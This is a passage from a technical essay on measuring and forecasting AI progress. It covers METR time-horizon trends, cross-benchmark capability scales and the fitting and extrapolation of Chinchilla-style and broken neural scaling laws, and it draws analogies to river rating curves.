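### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore as large an advance as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases.

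Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, a technique that psychologists developed for exams. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to the relation between human time and difficulty, and constrained it never to turn downwards. The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI.

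A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across the flat stretch. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though the two steps look identical on METR's chart.

The spline predicted results on left-out task families better than the straight line did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same curve for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of the trend's past more than estimates of its current level.

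They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from the spline did. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. That is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for forecasting when AI will manage month-long projects, because that forecast depends on the labels.

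The relation between time and difficulty may bend again above 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line, and note that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal a bend. Cotra suggests that one might arise because a month-long software project usually breaks into parts that different people can do, whereas an hour of debugging is hard to divide. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a project well may take months. But if it works even in part, difficulty would rise more slowly with human time, and horizons would lengthen quickly for reasons that the present tasks can't reveal.

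This would be the AI counterpart of a change of control. Writing and timing longer tasks is the nearest equivalent to surveying the floodplain in dry weather. It is slow and expensive, and it helps only if some models still fail the new tasks.

### Errors that shift a trend and errors that bend it

If horizons are this uncertain, their trend might seem worthless. It isn't, because some errors affect every model equally. Suppose the true horizon grows exponentially, so that

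log₂ H = a + d/D

where H is the horizon, d is the date, D is the doubling time and a is a constant. If a fault in the method multiplies every horizon by k, the logarithm of each one rises by log₂ k. The line moves up by that amount, but its slope, 1/D, stays the same.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured both effects. METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, averages based on few attempts, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

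An error of a factor of 2.3 in a time horizon equals 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, which is one of METR's estimates, the error shifts the date when the trend reaches any given horizon by about five months. That matters for planning next year, but much less for judging whether a capability is two years away or ten.

Some known biases make the measured horizons too low, and others make them too high. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent in the reanalysis, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. METR's noise correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third. METR also says its contractors know less about each task than someone doing equivalent work in an ordinary job, so its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take. Nobody has combined these corrections into one estimate,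 and applying only the one that suits an argument would be a mistake.

An error distorts the trend if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests a plausible example, that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though this can't be tested with the public data. Suppose that typical professionals set the times for 1-hour tasks, but the people who attempt 16-hour tasks work twice as fast and finish in 8. A model that advances from the first group of tasks to the second has doubled its task length four times, measured in typical professionals' time, but the chart shows only three doublings. If the measured doubling time were four months, the true one would be three.

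Overestimating how long people need for the long tasks would instead make progress look too fast. This is a real possibility, because nobody was timed on 26 of the 31 longest tasks. Both errors resemble the missed floodplain in the river example, which distorted the differences between large floods as well as their sizes.

### Replacing one suite with another

A benchmark on which models score near the maximum needs harder tasks, and adding tasks can change the scale. In early 2026, METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

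The new suite narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, and the changes followed a pattern.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
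| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Estimated horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which steepens the trend. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributes only a small part of the change to new testing software. The two GPT-4 models had the largest falls, and their horizons lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor predictor of difficulty. A small change in measured ability can produce a large change in the horizon there, so some of the steepening may come from the least reliable part of the scale.

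Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models measured on both the old and new suites. He plotted the logarithm of each model's new horizon against the logarithm of its old one. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old suite would therefore differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

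Seven models is a small sample. Costa's slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275 when one model at a time was left out, and he calculates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models if the noise and spread stayed the same. Still, changing the task suite shifted the doubling time more than any of the variations in the November reanalysis did, so the choice of tasks may distort the slope more than errors in timing people do.

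A hydrologist who moves a gauge can read the old and new gauges side by side for several years. METR can similarly run old models on new tasks, but only while those models remain available. It re-estimated just 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the first suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The three oldest points on its long-term trend still come from Time Horizon 1.0, so the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days.

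METR introduced another set of harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The old suite lacked long tasks, so time horizons based on the new ones should be more reliable for the strongest models. Whether these horizons continue the old series depends on how the two sets of tasks compare for models that have attempted both.

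METR also added work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the continued gains on checkable work, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a long time horizon can do any job of that length.

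### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Another way past the top of a benchmark is to join it to harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

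C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models score 90 percent on one benchmark and 40 percent on another, the fit assigns the second a higher difficulty. Researchers can then compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, because models in between were tested on some of both. The scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

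The method doesn't need one test that covers the whole range, but it still has the least information at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a large change in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. METR's old suite had the opposite problem, with too few tasks that the best models fail. In both cases, evaluators need to locate the middle of the curve but have data from only one end.

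The S-curve is also a choice, and it can greatly affect the result. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. When he transformed the scores with the inverse of the S-curve, the slope between the tests was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that a constant shift would produce. The slope was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the scores. The first result fits the Rosetta method's assumption, but with six models the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25 percent or more.

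Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons. They fitted the conversion to about 60 percent of the models with a METR horizon and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion is steep, so small errors at the top of the index become large ones when forecasters express the result in hours. An error of 0.1 in capability, about two months of progress at the rate they measured, changes the estimated horizon by about 45 percent.

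Analysts now use the index to judge whether progress is accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found progress since October 2025 about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison assumes that one unit near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one unit lower down. If the fit still overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, models that begin to pass them will appear to have advanced further than they have. New scores should gradually correct this error, but the most recent gains are based on the fewest scores.

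### Shared sources of error

The Rosetta scale and METR's horizons agree, which is evidence that both track something real. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the level or slope of the trend if the tests share the same faults. A critic of METR's chart, commenting at the news site Transformer, argues that they do, because other benchmarks' time horizons often rely on guessed task lengths, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI developers train models intensively for all of them. If the critic is right, averaging the benchmarks would not remove their shared errors, just as averaging flood flows read from one faulty rating curve would not remove the curve's error.

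Costa tried to count the independent sources of AI measurements. His record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 contained 71 substantive measurements, of which 52, or 73 percent, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard index of concentration, the record was equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources.

Costa's figure depends on what he included and how he counted it. He calls the record an audit sample, "not a census", and he selected the systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons. METR's 52 measurements also appear to be the 50 and 80 percent horizons of 26 systems, with each pair read from a single fitted curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent, which is still a majority from one set of tasks and one procedure.

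The sample is even smaller for relating horizons to training compute. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a METR horizon and a public compute estimate, largely because developers of closed models rarely disclose compute. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights has a horizon in Costa's record, although METR lists earlier measurements of several such models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Running the current tasks on more models with downloadable weights would add systems to the sample whose compute is already public.

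## Fitting a scaling law and extending it to larger training runs

In the river example, a rating curve that fitted every gauging was 26 percent too low in a large flood because its formula left out the floodplain. A scaling law extended to a larger training run can also fail because its formula leaves something out. A more basic problem is that, even if the formula is right, the small runs may not contain enough information to determine its constants.

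### The formula and the usual fit

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and used the results to design a larger one called Chinchilla. Their formula, the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B·D^(−β) is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduces A·N^(−α) by 55 percent.

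Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. If the developer always chooses the combination that minimizes the loss, the law reduces to a single power of compute, L = E + K·C^(−γ), where C is the compute, K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to fit the five constants. The residual for each run is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss, so an error of 1 percent counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. The misfit is the sum of the Huber losses of these residuals over all runs. The Huber loss squares small residuals but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few failed runs can't dominate the fit. The usual threshold between small and large is 0.001, or about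 0.1 percent of the loss.

The constants with the lowest misfit can't be found algebraically, so the program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until the misfit stops falling. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, researchers repeat it from many starting points and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points.

### Two curves that agree on the data

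Suppose a developer's runs span a thousandfold range of compute C, measured in multiples of the smallest run's compute. Two possible scaling laws are 1.80 + 1.20·C^(−0.15) and 1.70 + 1.30·C^(−0.131).

| Compute | Floor 1.80, exponent 0.15 | Floor 1.70, exponent 0.131 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.661 |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.411 |
| 1,000 (largest run) | 2.226 | 2.226 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 1.913 |

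The two curves differ by at most half a percent within the range of the runs, and by 2 percent at a thousand times the compute of the largest run. But developers often want to know how much compute they need to reach a given loss, and the curves' predictions of that differ far more. The curve with the higher floor predicts that a loss of 1.85 takes 1.6 billion units of compute, about 110 times the 14 million that the other predicts. The curve with the lower floor reaches 1.75 at about 63 billion units, and the other never reaches it.

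The curves can agree so well because a smaller exponent, α, can offset a lower floor, E. At any point on such a curve, the loss falls at a rate of α(L − E) per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Near the middle of the observed range, that rate is 0.15 × 0.715 = 0.107 for one curve and 0.131 × 0.827 = 0.108 for the other. The runs therefore determine the product well but constrain each factor much less. Only the curvature distinguishes the two curves, and it differs by about 12 percent.

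Subtracting the losses of successive runs cancels the floor, which is one way to isolate the exponent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, use such differences to find a starting point for their fits. If each run has ten times the compute of the last, each drop in loss is 10^(−α) times the drop before it. In the example, the ratio of the first two drops is 0.71 for one curve and 0.74 for the other. But if the loss measured at C = 10 is half a percent too high, the first ratio becomes 0.78, which is enough to hide the difference between the curves.

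A rating curve has a similar trade-off between its exponent and h₀, the stage at which flow stops. A hydrologist can survey h₀ when the river is low, but nobody can measure a scaling law's floor directly. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agree well near the data, but their floors differ widely. If someone extends such curves far beyond the data to choose between two model designs, the choice depends almost entirely on two poorly estimated floors.

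The choice of runs also affects the fit. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and both shrinking terms are powers of N. When α and β are close, as they are in language models, the fit can hardly separate the two terms. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) takes laws fitted to runs at a single ratio and tests them on runs at other ratios. The typical error was five times what the fit's own uncertainty suggested for the Chinchilla law, and more than seven times for an older formula by Kaplan and colleagues.

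*Skaling* fitted the Chinchilla law to one full grid of runs and to an L-shaped subset of it. Here too, the choice of runs affected the error, which was four times as large on the most distant runs with the subset as with the full grid. The paper's new formula did far better than the Chinchilla law with the subset, but its advantage on those distant runs nearly disappeared with the full grid. A better spread of runs can therefore provide some of the same gain as a better formula.

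### The range of near-optimal fits

The usual procedure returns one set of constants, even if very different sets fit almost as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) study all the sets whose misfit is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible. They call the disagreement among these fits a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for different models that explain the same data about equally well.

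Mlodozeniec and Frei search for fits by elimination, because a program that only improves on its starting guesses can't rule out better or different fits elsewhere. They treat the possible values of the constants as a box with one dimension per constant, and rewrite the formula so that raising any constant never lowers the predicted loss of any run in the data. The corner where every constant is at its lowest then gives the lowest loss that any fit in the box can predict for each run, and the opposite corner gives the highest.

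If a run's measured loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box misses that loss by at least its distance from the range. Adding up these distances gives a lower limit on the misfit anywhere in the box. If the limit is higher than the misfit of the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It stops when it has proved that no remaining box can contain a fit that improves on the best one found by more than the tolerance.

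A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest losses that any near-optimal fit predicts for a chosen larger run. For a law with three constants, each of these two losses took less than a minute to compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is loss and C is compute, to ten artificial training runs of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations with random errors of about 2 percent. They found two solutions whose misfits differed by less than 0.12 percent. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two curves differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Their search over possible fits guarantees that every fit within 1 percent of the best possible misfit predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale.

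The true loss at 300 times the largest run is about 0.045, less than half the lower limit of this range. It comes from the curve Mlodozeniec and Frei used to generate the runs, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The near-optimal fits all reproduce this flattening with a floor, which the true curve doesn't have. The certified range fully covers the uncertainty in the constants, but it is valid only if the formula is right.

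They designed this example to be ambiguous, so its 74.6-fold gap is weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are. They also examined four published sets of runs: the original Chinchilla runs, Meta's runs for Llama 3, Marin's Delphi runs and a set from Apple. For each set, they fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law in roughly the usual way, with 3,125 starting points. They then searched for constants that fitted at least as well as the original fit but gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's compute. The resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

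The gaps for the published runs are not guaranteed, because a certified search over five constants at such small tolerances would have taken too much computation. Mlodozeniec and Frei used an ordinary search, which may have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges could be wider but not narrower. But part of each gap comes from poor optimization. The usual fits had misfits between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum, which allowed many alternative fits. Starting the optimization from more points generally narrowed the range, though not always.

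Marin's own forecast from the Delphi runs was accurate at the same distance, so these results don't mean that such forecasts usually fail. Differences also look much larger in compute than in loss. In the two-curve example, the 2 percent gap in loss at C = 1,000,000 is equivalent to a 3.5-fold gap in compute. But a developer who reports only the best fit doesn't show how many other fits the data allow. Developers should at least report the range of forecasts from fits that are nearly as good.

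Another option is Bayesian inference, which BaRatin uses for rivers. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses it to produce a distribution of possible curves instead of a single best fit. As with rivers, these curves can include a break beyond the data only if the prior allows for one.

### How the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws came to disagree

Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of 0.50. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model is 155 times as large under Kaplan's law, but only 32 times as large under Hoffmann's, with more training data. Developers who followed Kaplan's law built very large models and trained them on too little data.

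*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings hardly matter to the count in a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters.

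To test this explanation, Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's study using the Chinchilla law. They generated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left embeddings out of the parameter count, and obtained an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Without embeddings, the relation between compute and the best model size isn't a power law, but it looks like one over a limited range. They also trained five small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

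Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to three causes: the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that need to change with scale. Correcting all three gave excellent agreement with Chinchilla. Pearce and Song found that optimizer choices made less difference, but their models had fewer than 5 million parameters, so exactly how much each cause contributed is still unclear.

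Other small-scale fits show the same bias. Zhao and Ren estimated an exponent of 0.67 from small pilot runs in the Chinchilla data, and their corrections lowered it to 0.53. Kaplan's extrapolation failed much as a weir formula does once high water downstream drowns the weir. The fitted line described the small models well enough, but part of what produced its slope disappeared at larger scales.

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss to compute without a floor, which gave an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla exponent for the loss above the floor is 0.178. Much of the difference arises because fitting a lower floor gives a smaller exponent. At a loss of 2.7, Kaplan's curve falls by 0.057 × 2.7 = 0.154 per unit of log compute, and the Chinchilla curve, with a floor of 1.82, falls by 0.178 × (2.7 − 1.82) = 0.157.

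### What the Chinchilla replication found

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways, only one of which involved fitting the formula for L. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate that fit. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered them to a precision of about 0.01 from the colors of the points in a published chart. They excluded five outliers, which left 240 runs.

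| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The new constants fit the data significantly better. They also imply about 20 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for the model, while the original constants imply about 70. For models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the two versions agree to within about 1.2 percent. For a model with a trillion parameters, the new constants predict a loss of 1.88 and the original constants predict 1.79, which is below the lowest loss the new fit allows at any scale.

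Hoffmann and colleagues reported a narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require around 600,000 training runs.

The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the misfit so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. The program also stopped too early when they refitted the law to resampled data to estimate its uncertainty. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so every resample seemed to produce the same constants.

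*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an independent check that also read the data from the chart and found an interval more than 40 times as wide as the original. The narrow interval reappeared when each new fit started from the same finished solution, a common shortcut. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* found a similar problem with Kaplan's formula, where the optimizer left two of the four constants almost exactly at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that the optimizer didn't move the constants. Chinchilla's central conclusion survived, since the refitted exponent of 0.51 still implies that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

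### Breaks as changes of control

A single power law assumes that loss depends on scale in the same way throughout. Hydrologists give a rating curve a new segment when the control changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, do something similar with a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

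Here y is the measure of performance and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp break. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

With enough breaks, this formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is little evidence that it will predict larger runs. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues therefore tested it on larger runs that they had left out of the fit. It gave the best predictions on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the next best formulas. In most of their charts, however, the fitted points already covered the area around a break. The tests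 therefore show that the formula can continue a curve once a break has begun to appear, which is much easier than predicting a break beforehand.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The position of a break in one quantity can now depend on the others. The extended formula made the best predictions on 61 percent of image tasks and 89 percent of language tasks.

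Reinforcement learning is a more drastic change because it uses compute differently. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the Chinchilla law describes how its loss falls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. N and D don't capture the compute used for these attempts, and loss on held-out text doesn't measure what the model gains from them. If forecasters plot performance against total compute, models from before and after the introduction of reinforcement learning belong on different curves, just as gaugings from a river channel and its floodplain need different power laws.

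Reinforcement learning therefore needs its own curve, fitted to its own runs. A success-rate curve can't rise above 100 percent and may level off well below that. It is hard to estimate this plateau from early runs, while the curve is still rising, just as it is hard to estimate the floor of a loss curve. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues report that their unified law extrapolated reinforcement-learning results accurately. That is encouraging for developers who already have such runs, but it doesn't help those who have only pretraining data.

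### Whether a break can be foreseen

The formula for a broken law can be used to estimate how detectable a break is before training runs reach it. Suppose the exponent increases by 0.2 at the break and the largest run used a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the excess loss of the largest run is already 1.9 percent below the original power law. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.25, the difference is 0.0005 percent, which is too small to detect. Even the 1.9 percent might go unnoticed, because a slightly different floor or exponent could account for most of it.

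Caballero, Jaini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an artificial puzzle in which a network has to find the 4 relevant inputs out of 40. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. Their law extrapolated this behavior correctly. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaged over infinitely many runs, and found that the law could still extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points came close enough to it.

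We can predict more distant breaks only if we know what causes them. The clearest example of such a cause is a shortage of text. The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the training sets of language models would match all public human-written text in size in 2026. After that, developers have to reuse text or find other sources.

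One recent law accounts for reuse by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the model trains on them, and P, δ, γ and κ are constants to be fitted. If the model trains on each token only once, R − 1 is zero and the term disappears. Single-pass runs therefore provide no information about these four constants, however many runs there are.

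Knowing the cause still doesn't guarantee a good forecast. When Baron and colleagues applied this law to 100 million unique tokens, it predicted that the best achievable loss would stop falling at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations and then rise. Earlier studies had missed this strange result because they used too little compute to reach the turning point. Baron and colleagues attribute the rise to the training method of previous researchers, who used the same settings at every scale and trained only one model at a time.

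Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings with scale and averaged the predictions of several models. Their loss reached 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and fell below 3.20 at 10²⁰, compared with a best of 3.35 for the older method. They checked their recommendations at up to 12 times the compute used in the fit, though 100 million tokens is tiny by commercial standards. Forecasters could foresee the shortage of text years ahead, but its effect depends on how developers respond.

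### What theory says about the exponent

For a simple channel or weir, hydrologists can derive the exponent of the rating curve from hydraulics and use a survey to find where that exponent will stop applying. Theories of scaling laws are useful to a forecaster to the extent that they can predict a scaling law's exponent and where it will stop applying.

In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren describe several mechanisms that produce power laws. In one, a model divides the space of inputs into small regions and learns an approximate answer for each. In the simplest case, the error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. In another, some features of the data are much rarer than others, and a model learns each feature when it first encounters it. If the features are ranked from most to least common, the exponent depends on how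 quickly their frequency and importance fall with rank.

These accounts explain why power laws are common, but they don't yet give usable values for the exponent. The exponent would be 0.167 if d were 6 and 0.143 if d were 7. That gap is wider than the one between the two curves in the worked example, so knowing d to the nearest whole number would not be enough to choose between them. Several mechanisms also produce the same kind of straight line, so the line alone can't show which mechanism is at work or when the trend will end. For instance, if the number of features is finite, the power law ends when there are none left to learn.

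Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to a hydraulic derivation. They consider how loss falls with the amount of training text when model size isn't a limit. Their theory uses two properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−k). The uncertainty about the next token also falls towards a limit as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part above the limit shrinks as n^(−g), where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

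With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a correlation only if it exceeds that noise, so the greatest distance it can use grows as D^(1/(2k)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss shrinks as

D^(−g/(2k))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and k = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141. Both predictions matched the learning curves of models trained on the same text. The researchers didn't fit any constants to those curves, although they needed trained models to measure g.

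The predictions are too imprecise for long extrapolations. The Wikipedia exponent is uncertain by 0.025 in either direction, which changes the forecast excess loss by about 15 percent at 300 times the data. The theory also doesn't give the floor or the height of the curve, so a forecaster has to estimate those from training runs. The tested models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for commercial models, which can use more than 100,000. They also suggest that other model designs might achieve larger exponents on the same text.

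The theory may be more useful for locating a break. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. The models in the study had too little data to use the correlations at longer distances. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once models have enough data. Researchers can measure these correlations by counting tokens, without training a model, much as a surveyor can measure a floodplain in dry weather. They can't use the counts to predict a break caused by the model's design or training.

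## Converting a predicted loss into benchmark scores and useful work

A scaling law predicts loss, but developers and forecasters usually want to know whether a model will pass an exam, repair a program or do a week of research. They therefore fit one curve from loss to benchmark score and another from benchmark score to useful work. Each curve is reliable only over the range covered by the models used to fit it. Errors in one step also carry into the next, as they do when a hydrologist uses an extended rating curve to estimate a design flood.

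### From 2 percent of loss to 28 points of accuracy

In the two-curve example, two scaling laws that fitted the same runs almost equally well predicted losses of 1.951 and 1.913 at a thousand times the compute of the largest run. Suppose that accuracy on some benchmark follows a logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(s(L − m)))

L is the loss, m is the loss at which a model answers half the questions correctly, and s is the steepness of the curve. If m is 1.93 and s is 30, the two losses give accuracies of about 35 and 63 percent. The laws' predicted losses differ by only 2 percent, but the resulting accuracies differ by 28 percentage points.

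On a much easier or harder benchmark, the same difference in loss would barely change the score.

| Benchmark | m | Accuracy at loss 1.951 | Accuracy at loss 1.913 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.10 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.8 points |
| Medium | 1.93 | 35% | 63% | 28 points |
| Hard | 1.75 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5 points |

If accuracy is a logistic function of loss, the curve's steepness at accuracy a, written as a fraction, is s × a × (1 − a), where s is a constant fitted to the benchmark. With s = 30, an error of 0.01 in loss moves the score by about 7.5 points at 50 percent accuracy but only 0.3 points at 99 percent. An accurate forecast of a score near 0 or 100 percent is therefore weak evidence that the underlying loss forecast was good.

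A half-point difference can still matter, because on the hard benchmark one law predicts about three times as many successes as the other. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, any success rate above zero would be transformative for a goal such as making scientific breakthroughs.

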